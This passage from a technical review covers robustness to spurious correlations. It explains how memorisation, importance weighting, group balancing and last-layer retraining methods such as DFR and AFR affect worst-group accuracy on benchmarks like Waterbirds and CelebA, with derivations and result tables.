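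Networks trained on images show the same pattern. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), ERM networks often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on those groups in validation and test data. The drop was especially steep when the spurious feature was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) offers indirect evidence that networks fit minority examples one by one. Its method uses a sign of memorisation in the fully trained network to identify likely minority examples. Rebalancing on that basis raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

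### Larger models, worse minority accuracy

If memorisation is the problem, models with more capacity to memorise should do worse on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training models of increasing size. A model is overparameterised when it has more than enough adjustable weights to fit every training example. All the models in the main experiment minimised a loss reweighted so that each group counted equally.

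The narrowest version of a small ResNet trained on CelebA got 12.4% of its worst training group wrong but scored 74.4% on its worst test group. Wide versions fitted every training example and scored below 40% on their worst test group. On Waterbirds, a fixed pretrained network turned each image into a list of numbers, a layer of random neurons transformed the list, and training fitted only the final linear layer. The best worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, came from a model with 90 random neurons that still made training errors. No model that fitted all the data exceeded 57.6%. Average accuracy rose with size on both datasets. Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so the small models needed reweighting to do well on the worst group.

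To find out which properties of the data cause this, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples with a majority share of 0.9. Each example had 100 core values, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious values, equal to the spurious attribute plus noise of variance 1. The best small model scored 71.5% on the worst group, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%. The harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size, and large models then had better worst-group accuracy than all the small ones. It also disappeared when the spurious values carried no information about the attribute, and the best model was again a large one.

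They also varied the spurious-core information ratio, which is the noise variance of the core values divided by that of the spurious values. A high ratio means the spurious attribute is easier to read from the input than the label is. Large models did worse than small ones only when this ratio was at least about 1.

Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. The numbers in the simulation fit this. The average of the 100 core values equals the label plus noise of variance 1, so a rule based on it is right 84% of the time and leaves about 480 of the 3,000 examples to memorise. A rule based on the spurious values leaves only the 300 minority examples. With equal groups, the spurious rule would leave 1,500. With a ratio of 1 and a majority share of 0.9, it would leave about 680, because the spurious values would often indicate the wrong attribute.

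### The minimum-norm argument

Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise with a linear model. Each input has one core value, one spurious value and N noise values, where N is far larger than the number of examples, n. The noise vectors of any two examples are then almost at right angles, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights changes its score on that example and on practically no other. The classifier memorises an example by adding a large multiple of that example's noise vector.

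Many classifiers fit all the training data. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, converges in direction to a particular one, the minimum-norm solution. Of all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest sum of squared weights. Raising one example's margin by r through its noise vector adds about r²/σ² to this sum, where σ² is the squared length of the vector. The quantity to minimise is therefore roughly

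w_c² + w_s² + (1/σ²) · Σᵢ rᵢ².

Here w_c and w_s are the weights on the core and spurious values, and rᵢ is 1 minus the margin those two values give example i, or zero if that margin is at least 1.

Suppose the spurious value is free of noise and the classifier ignores the core value. Majority examples then fall short by 1 − w_s and minority examples by 1 + w_s. If n/σ² is large, the first two terms hardly matter, and the best choice is w_s = 2λ − 1, which gives a total of 4λ(1−λ) · n/σ². The factor 4λ(1−λ) also measured the weakened pull towards the core feature in the first stage. If the classifier uses only the core value, with noise of variance 1 as in the simulation, the total is about 0.46 · n/σ² for any λ. The table compares these totals and gives the minority accuracy of the classifier that combines both features with the lowest total.

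| Majority share λ | Cost, spurious feature only (× n/σ²) | Cost, core feature only (× n/σ²) | Accuracy of the cheapest combination on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 21% |

The 42% at λ = 0.9 is close to the 45% that the large models reached in the simulation. The classifier could have scored 84% on every group by ignoring the spurious feature, but at λ = 0.9 that would have required about twice the lowest total of any combination.

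Sagawa and colleagues proved their theorem only for a more extreme case. If at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the spurious feature has very little noise, a sufficiently overparameterised classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. A reweighted classifier with no noise values to memorise from can keep that error below a quarter. They point out that their model relies more on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. A real network may do so because the spurious feature is simpler, as in the Boolean experiments on parities and staircases.

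Increasing model size does less harm to pretrained networks. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned image and language models with 3.4 million to about 100 million weights. With a suitable form of class balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data. Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. Pretraining may help because the network already has good bird features, which make the core feature less noisy and so reduce how much the network must memorise to use it.

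### Why removing examples worked better than upweighting

The formula for the minimum-norm solution contains no example weights. The solution must have a margin of at least 1 on every example, so repeating an example 62 times adds no new requirement. Removing majority examples, however, changes λ. In the table, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises minority accuracy from 42% to 84%, even though the classifier has less data.

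Sagawa and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data in CelebA and 4.6% in Waterbirds. With this reduced data, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, discarding the rest of the images improved results on the worst group without lowering the average. A large network trained on the reduced data scored 84.9% on the worst group and 88.9% on average, while the best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, scored 74.4% and 88.7%. The large network was trained on the reduced data from the start, so the comparison does not establish that a second stage of training on such data would undo what a network had already memorised.

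### Memorisation in a few neurons

If a network stores its minority examples in a few neurons, it might be possible to remove those neurons directly. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for such neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. (A "neuron" here is a channel, a filter that the network applies across the whole image.) They ranked the neurons by the size of either their weights or the gradient of a group's loss, set the top one, two or three to zero, and measured how much each group's accuracy changed. The table shows the results for the three neurons with the largest weights.

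| Group | Training accuracy | Change | Test accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 0.9 points | 97.0% | 1.8 points |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 1.6 points | 35.7% | 2.2 points |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 10.7 points | 57.0% | 0.3 points |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 0.3 points | 96.3% | 0.2 points |

When You et al. instead zeroed neurons chosen by gradient, training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points in a minority group and at most 2.2 in a majority group. Replacing the neurons' weights with small random values had similar effects, and adding a little noise to the weights had weaker effects. On CelebA, zeroing a single neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and 4.9 for blond women. They conclude that a few critical neurons memorise the minority examples, since zeroing these neurons mostly affects training accuracy.

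The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. There are only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.7 points is six images. Among landbirds on water, test accuracy changed slightly more than training accuracy, whereas memorisation would make training accuracy change more. The network also misclassified more than half of its training images of landbirds on water, so it had not memorised most of them. Minority examples tend to have small margins, so almost any disturbance to the network would change its predictions on a larger share of them than of majority examples.

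You and colleagues also built a second stage on this idea. After 40 epochs of ERM (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they fine-tuned the network so that its representation of an image matched that of a copy with the top 0.01% of neurons removed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to as much as 57.8% on CelebA. Some of the gain came from using squared error instead of cross-entropy in the fine-tuning stage. With cross-entropy, the Waterbirds figure was 71.3%. The method also implicitly gives more weight to images on which the network and the pruned copy disagree, so it is partly a form of rebalancing.

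The problem may also show in how widely a group's examples scatter in the representation. LaBonte and colleagues computed each group's covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in φ(x) vary together within the group. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the variance along the direction in which the group is most spread out. Within each class, it was larger for the minority group than for the majority group in every run but one, even after class balancing. They call this spectral imbalance. The class with the larger imbalance usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. This might be because a widely scattered group is harder to keep on one side of a boundary, but the evidence is only a correlation. Small samples also tend to inflate the largest eigenvalue, so the estimate for a group of 56 images may be too high.

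### Why example weights fade

The minimum-norm argument predicts that importance weights stop mattering once a model has fitted all its data. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed this in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs and multiplied the loss on one class by a fixed weight, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number.

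The differently weighted networks also labelled individual test images alike. After a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, 82% of them agreed on an image's label, on average. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. BERT, a language model, behaved the same way when fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, but its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. When Byrd and Lipton instead removed examples from one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other, and upweighting the reduced class did not shift them back.

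The shape of the loss explains why the weights fade. For an example that the network already classifies well, cross-entropy is close to e^(−z), where z is the margin. Multiplying by a weight a gives

a · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln a)),

so the weight acts as if the margin were smaller by the constant ln a. For a = 256 this constant is 5.5. The shift is decisive while margins are around 5, but the loss keeps falling as margins grow, and at a margin of 500 the shift is about 1%. The boundary is then almost where it would be without weights.

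*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that importance weights do not change which linear classifier training converges to when a linear boundary can separate the data. It extended the result to the margins of certain neural networks with a vanishing penalty on large parameters. Convergence is slow, with an error that shrinks like 1/ln t after t steps, so the weights can still matter in any training run of ordinary length. If the model cannot separate the data, the weights also change what training converges to, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives the best weights for retraining the last layer in that setting.

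Anything that stops the margins from growing should preserve the effect of reweighting. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, partly preserved it. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training but does not limit the size of the scores, did not. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a strong L2 penalty raised the worst-group accuracy of large reweighted models but lowered their average accuracy. Group DRO needs similar regularisation. With an L2 penalty, the effect of a given example weight depends on the strength of the penalty. However, in a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), an L2 penalty did not restore the effect when the classes were imbalanced.

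### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that reweighting fails because of the exponential tail of the loss rather than the size of the model. They replace it with a polynomial tail, where the loss at a large margin z is 1/z^α for some α > 0. With α = 1, an example of weight a contributes a/z = 1/(z/a) to the loss. The weight therefore divides the margin by a, whereas with an exponential tail it subtracts a constant, so its effect is as strong at a margin of 500 as at 5. They prove that gradient descent on this loss converges to a direction that depends on the weights.

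Their error analysis assumes that each class forms a cluster, that the larger class has τ times as many examples, and that the test set is balanced. If the imbalance is severe enough, the classifier that cross-entropy converges to has a test error of at least 1/8. With the polynomial-tailed loss, the error can approach zero, but the weight on the smaller class must be about τ³ rather than the usual τ. In this model, an example's influence on the final classifier grows only with the cube root of its weight, so a tenfold imbalance needs a weight of about 1,000.

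Wang and colleagues tested the weighted polynomial loss on networks trained past the point of fitting all their data, without regularisation. One task had ten cats for every dog, and the other used 2% of CelebA, with only 33 blond men. The polynomial loss gave significantly higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped the polynomial loss further but made little difference to cross-entropy. When they stopped training early, both losses improved, and the polynomial loss had a significant advantage only on cats and dogs. Plain cross-entropy on a dataset balanced by removing examples was also highly competitive. The polynomial loss is therefore most useful when training must continue until the network fits all its data.

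### When repeating the smaller class backfires

In these results, weights eventually have no effect. LaBonte and colleagues found a case in which weights help at first, but the benefit is then lost. They fine-tuned large pretrained networks and balanced the classes, but not the groups, by upsampling or upweighting the smaller class. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. Training was long, with about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. Stopping at the right time avoided most of the drop.

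LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men. Upsampling and removal both make blond men about 2.9% of the examples the network sees. But with upsampling, each blond image appears 5.7 times as often as each non-blond image, and blond men are still only 0.9% of the distinct images. Removal makes them 2.9% of the distinct images. If a network needs to memorise each distinct image only once, the share of distinct images matters more in long training. LaBonte and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

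Removal also has a weakness, because on Waterbirds it discards most of the landbirds on water. The paper's compromise, mixture balancing, first removes random examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class to close the remaining gap. At a ratio of 2:1, Waterbirds keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 under removal alone, and each waterbird appears twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under upsampling alone.

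The mixture gave the best worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods on Waterbirds (81.1%, at 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1). On CelebA it made the collapse less severe, but removal alone was still best, at 74.1%. The first step of the mixture is necessary, since keeping all the data and only adjusting how often each class was sampled gave worse results.

### Choosing the second dataset and when to stop

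Fine-tuning on a second dataset helps little if the network has already memorised its examples. At a margin of 5, a minority example's loss gradient has a magnitude of 0.007. Equalising the Waterbirds groups requires giving it 62 times the weight, which raises this to 0.41, but at a margin of 10 the weighted gradient is only 0.003. Even when reweighting restores the gradient, training may strengthen the memorised details rather than the core feature. New minority examples avoid this problem because the network still gets many of them wrong. If new examples are scarce, collecting a few more from the minority should help more than repeating the old ones.

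When the second dataset has to come from the first, counting the examples in each group before discarding any is worthwhile. Removing examples is safe if no small group loses any. Otherwise, partial removal followed by moderate repetition is a reasonable alternative, although LaBonte and colleagues tested it only for balancing classes. Removing examples until all groups are the same size gives the best balance, but it leaves only 224 images in Waterbirds, which may be too few to update every weight of a large network.

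The length of training matters most when the balance comes from weights or repetition. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, common classes are learned about √R times faster than rare ones, where R is the imbalance ratio. Suitable weights remove this difference in speed, but training ends at the same solution with or without them. The benefit of weighting therefore disappears as the network fits the remaining examples.

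Training loss does not show when to stop training, because it keeps falling while the network memorises the minority examples. Worst-group accuracy on validation data can show this, but measuring it requires group labels. The lowest accuracy over the classes can be measured without group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues found that it selected the same balancing method and ratio as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. They used it to choose between methods after full training runs, so it is still unknown whether it also picks a good stopping point.

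## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

In the two-number model, balanced data lowers the spurious margin, and it can do this by shrinking the outgoing weights of the neurons that detect the background. Last-layer retraining can change only outgoing weights, because it keeps the representation φ fixed. It works only if φ already contains the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can use, so the results also show what the first stage learned.

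### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the imbalanced data, without balancing anything.
2. Take a set of examples with group labels, usually from the validation set. Keep the whole of the smallest group and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others.
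3. Run these examples through the frozen network, record φ(x) for each, and rescale every entry of φ(x) to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because Waterbirds has only about 500 balanced validation images for fitting 2,048 weights. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helped most on CelebA, where a single draw gave 85% and an average of three gave 88.6%.

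| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR performs about as well as group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. It also works after a poor first stage. An ERM network trained with stronger weight decay scored only 24.1% on its worst Waterbirds group, but retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%.

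The averages fall because they give most weight to the majority groups, for which the background was a useful clue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment and reported accuracy for each group. Retraining raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water. It lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 95.6% for landbirds on land, so at least 4% of those test images went from right to wrong.

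### Where the core feature comes from

DFR's success shows that φ contains the core feature, but on Waterbirds much of that feature comes from ImageNet pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the first stage and fitted a last layer directly on ImageNet features, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, about four points below full DFR. DFR reached only 53.9% when they started the first stage from random weights. CelebA is better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature from imbalanced data. There, ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, and retraining the last layer of a network that started from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

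In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested the CelebA representation more directly. They cropped the hair from 29,300 portraits, placed it on a plain grey background, and retrained the last layer on 428 of these pictures, 107 from each group. On the worst group of the remaining hair pictures, a network first trained on the original imbalanced data scored 86.3%, while one first trained on balanced data scored 82.7%. Balancing CelebA by removing images leaves at most 3.4% of them, so the first network may have learned hair better simply because it trained on more images.

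The representation also separates the bird and background features well enough that a last layer can reduce one feature's contribution to the score without losing the other's. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a Waterbirds network's score on a complete picture with its scores on the bird alone and on the background alone. The two partial scores added up to roughly the full score, as the two-number model assumes.

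The same pattern appeared when the task was reversed, so that the network classified the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full images and 93.1% on images with the birds removed. A fixed bias toward backgrounds over birds therefore does not explain the network's reliance on backgrounds in the usual task.

### An apparent free lunch

DFR needs group labels for its second dataset. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, reported that retraining could work without them. They kept part of the training data out of the first stage and retrained the last layer on it, balancing the classes but not the groups. Worst-group accuracy improved substantially, even though the groups in this held-out data were as unequal as before. They left the reason as an open question, since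 a layer retrained on data with the same majority share should rely on the spurious feature just as much.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected a combination of two effects. The first was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards their mean. Majority examples dominate that mean, so a last layer that separates the class means would be biased towards the majority. Held-out examples do not collapse, because the network never trained on them. The second effect was that gradient descent tends to approach the minimum-norm solution, also called the maximum-margin classifier because it keeps the closest training example as far from the boundary as possible. Under certain conditions, this classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy. Retraining on held-out examples,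 which are more spread out, might therefore find a fairer boundary even without balanced groups.

Neither effect held up. To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_within · Σ_between⁺),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_within describes how representations vary around their class mean, and Σ_between describes how the class means differ. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Complete collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. It dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

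The margin explanation also failed. A group's smallest held-out margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer was still some distance from the maximum-margin classifier, consistent with the very slow convergence that theory predicts.

### Group balance explains the gain

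Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of a minority group divided by the size of the majority group in its class. They used ratios from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, so the majority group made up from about 95% down to 50% of its class. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. The comparison networks, trained by ERM alone, also received the held-out examples, so retraining had no advantage in data.

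Retraining significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the first-stage data, and less balanced data tended to lower it. A network retrained at a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as an ERM network trained at that ratio from the start, with the closest match on CivilComments.

Averaged over the five ratios, the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retrained networks was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. At one ratio on CelebA it was only 0.35. With so few ratios, each coefficient is calculated from only a few points, so the accuracies themselves are stronger evidence than the correlations.

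MultiNLI also departed from the pattern in that its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing Qiao and colleagues, who found that the best mixture for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share. Equal groups can still be better than the original imbalance, as DFR's rise from 65.9% to 74.7% shows.

At the benchmarks' natural group ratios, retraining the last layer without class balancing in either stage lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM on all four datasets. The networks had not memorised the held-out examples, so fresh examples alone are not enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

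The earlier gains had two sources. On Waterbirds, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had retrained on half of the validation set, where each class has as many pictures on land as on water. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups, which makes class-balanced retraining a form of DFR. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had upsampled the smaller class during the first stage, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse in long training. Retraining therefore started from a network with lower worst-group accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

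Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining could undo such a collapse. On CelebA, upweighting the smaller class in the first stage produced a very poor network, yet retraining its last layer brought worst-group accuracy to within one standard deviation of that of the best class-balanced ERM network. The representation must therefore have kept most of the information needed for classification. A few combinations of balancing methods beat every ERM network by more than one standard deviation, possibly because the choice of held-out examples also matters.

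### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Class balancing changes the group balance only as a side effect. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), aims at it without using group labels to train. It runs the ERM network on held-out examples and gives example i the weight

ωᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−γ p̂ⱼ).

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and β(y) is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. The parameter γ ≥ 0 controls how strongly the weights favour examples the network gets wrong, and is unrelated to the margins γc and γs. At γ = 0, only the class weights remain. At γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 gets about 34 times the weight of one from the same class with p̂ = 0.9.

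Minority examples tend to have a low p̂, so the weights shift towards them. In an example with four groups, γ = 4.4 gave the two minority groups 15% and 31% of the total weight, and the two majority groups 23% and 31%. On Waterbirds, class weights alone would give the two minority groups a combined 5%. AFR could not shift the weights this way using examples that the network had memorised, because p̂ would be close to 1 for all of them.

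Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR and class-balanced retraining both succeed mainly by balancing the groups implicitly. They therefore expect DFR, which balances the groups exactly, to set an upper limit on how well retraining methods can perform without group labels. MultiNLI may be an exception, since equal group sizes are not the best mixture for it. On CelebA, DFR consistently did better when it equalised the groups by removing examples than when it used upsampling or upweighting.

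### How much weight the smaller class needs

The usual way to weight a smaller class is by the ratio of the class sizes. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar show that this is too little when the last layer has many weights for the number of retraining examples. Their result concerns two classes, not groups within classes. Let π₊ be the minority class's share of the examples and π₋ the majority's, and let δ = d/n, where d is the number of entries in φ(x) and n the number of retraining examples. With squared loss, the two classes have equal test error when each minority example has the weight

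ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ).

When there are many examples, δ is near zero and the right weight is close to the usual ratio. If π₊ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual ratio is 4 and the second term is 3 · 0.2/0.2 = 3, so the right weight is 4 + 3 = 7.

Stromberg and colleagues derive the formula from a system of equations for very large d and n, but a shorter argument gives the same answer. Squared loss penalises the square of an example's shortfall, which is 1 minus its margin. Fitting a layer to an example multiplies that example's shortfall by 1 − h, compared with a fit that leaves the example out. The number h is the example's leverage, and the leverages of all examples add up to d. Writing h₊ and h₋ for the leverage in each class, we have three conditions:

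- The average leverage is δ, so π₊h₊ + π₋h₋ = δ.
- An example's weight multiplies its value of h/(1 − h), so h₊/(1 − h₊) = ρ · h₋/(1 − h₋).
- At the best value of b, the weighted shortfalls of the two classes cancel. If both classes do equally well on new examples, this means ρπ₊(1 − h₊) = π₋(1 − h₋).

Substituting the second condition into the third gives π₊h₊ = π₋h₋, so each class accounts for half of the total leverage. Hence h₊ = δ/(2π₊) and h₋ = δ/(2π₋), and the weight is

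ρ = (π₋/π₊) · (1 − h₋)/(1 − h₊) = (2π₋ − δ)/(2π₊ − δ),

which is the original formula in simpler form. In the example, h₊ is 0.5 and h₋ is 0.125. Fitting thus removes half of a minority example's shortfall but only an eighth of a majority example's. The layer has partly memorised the minority, which weakens its pull on the boundary, and the weight has to rise from 4 to 4 · 0.875/0.5 = 7 to compensate.

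Leverage cannot reach 1 here, so the formula requires δ < 2π₊, which means d must be less than twice the number of minority examples. Beyond that limit, no finite weight makes the two errors equal, and the minority class does worse however heavily it is weighted.

Making errors equal does not necessarily make them much lower. The table shows solutions to Stromberg and colleagues' equations for the same shares and δ, with each class mean two standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes.

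| Retraining method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight 4 (usual ratio) | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight 7 (equal errors) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Removing majority examples | 9.1% | 9.1% |

By their equations, the larger weight lowers the worst-class error by only about 0.1 percentage points and raises the majority-class error by 1.4 points, though they describe it as strongly outperforming the usual weight in this setting. Its advantage over removal is much larger, because removal discards 60% of the examples here and so raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. Removal did better than weights in large networks that could memorise everything, but a last layer that cannot fit all its examples remains sensitive to weights.

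Applying the formula to a real network requires a value for d, and the number of entries in φ(x) is too high. Stromberg and colleagues used the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance, which was three for a hair-texture task on CelebA and two for telling aeroplanes from trucks. With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 for the hair task instead of the usual 3.8, and this larger weight considerably reduced the worst-class error. With 1,000 images, the two weights are nearly equal, and neither was the best in practice. The theory also assumes that each class forms a round Gaussian cluster, so it doesn't cover classes that a spurious feature splits into groups.

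### Adding fairness constraints

Retraining only the small last layer is also useful when the training objective includes a fairness term, because a large network can satisfy that term on its training data without becoming fairer on new data. Mao and colleagues report that Cherepanova and colleagues found this even when they applied the fairness term only while fine-tuning the whole network on held-out data.

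Mao and colleagues froze the representation and fitted a new last layer to group-balanced data with one of three constraints. The first, equalised odds, adds a penalty when error rates for the same true label differ between groups, such as men and women. The second penalises differences in overall accuracy, and the third minimises the highest loss of any group. On CelebA, last-layer training improved every fairness measure and narrowed the gap between training and test data, compared with training the full network under constraints. Combining balanced data with a constraint gave the best fairness but somewhat lower accuracy.

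Kirichenko and colleagues also got better results from retraining fewer weights. When they reset layers to random values and retrained them on the balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% with the last layer alone, 83.0% with the last block of layers and 77.8% with the whole network. On Waterbirds, retraining the whole network gave only 35.6%. Because the layers started from random values, these results don't show what happens when a second stage continues from the trained weights.

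### When the first stage never saw the minority

If the first stage on Waterbirds contains no minority examples, the background predicts the label perfectly, so the network need not learn to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this case by deleting the minority groups from the first stage and then retraining the last layer on a balanced sample of the training data that included minority examples. They ran the same test on the other three benchmarks, where the correlation need not become perfect. On CelebA, for instance, they deleted only the blond men, which left both blond and non-blond women in the data. The table compares the results with those of the same retraining after an ordinary first stage.

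| Dataset | Ordinary first stage | After retraining | First stage without minority groups | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the network first trained without the minority group did better after retraining than the one trained with it. This fits the memorisation explanation: once a network has memorised the blond men in its training data, their representations no longer resemble those of new blond men, so a last layer fitted to them learns the wrong boundary. Fresh examples therefore help when the groups are balanced, although fresh examples alone did not help in Hill and colleagues' experiments. Someone with few minority examples may do better to save them for retraining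 the last layer than to use them in both stages.

These networks all began with general pretraining, which could have supplied the core feature. Results were more mixed in two experiments without it. In a five-class version of Colored MNIST, a small network trained with a perfect match between colour and digit had 0% accuracy on its worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this to 77.3%. When colour and digit matched 95% of the time, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without any correlation.

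The second experiment joined a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, to a harder image, the core feature, which determined the label. When the two agreed in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, retraining the last layer could recover the core feature almost perfectly. When they always agreed, the result depended on which harder images were used. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the network trained on these pictures with a control network that had learned only to tell 0 from 1. Retraining the control's last layer gave 92.5% accuracy for telling 7 from 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The network trained on the joined pictures reached 99% on 7 and 9, but did no better than the control on clothes or vehicles. There is no sign that it had learned the core feature for either of those, and the high accuracy on clothes came from general-purpose detectors of strokes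 and shapes.

Balancing cannot help if the missing group is also missing from every later dataset, because there are no examples of it to weight. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, trained networks in a single stage on another version of Colored MNIST with one group absent. The worst group scored 9.7% with ERM, 44.1% with group DRO, and 59.6% with their own method, which penalises differences between the average representations of groups in the same class.

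### When the core feature is noisy

On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label without exception and the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that last-layer retraining depends on this advantage. They analyse a linear network with two layers, in which the core feature predicts the label with noise of variance η_c² and the spurious feature reflects the label with noise of variance η_s². The predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share

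α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

of the weight, and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, α is 0.8. If it has twice the standard deviation, α is 0.2.

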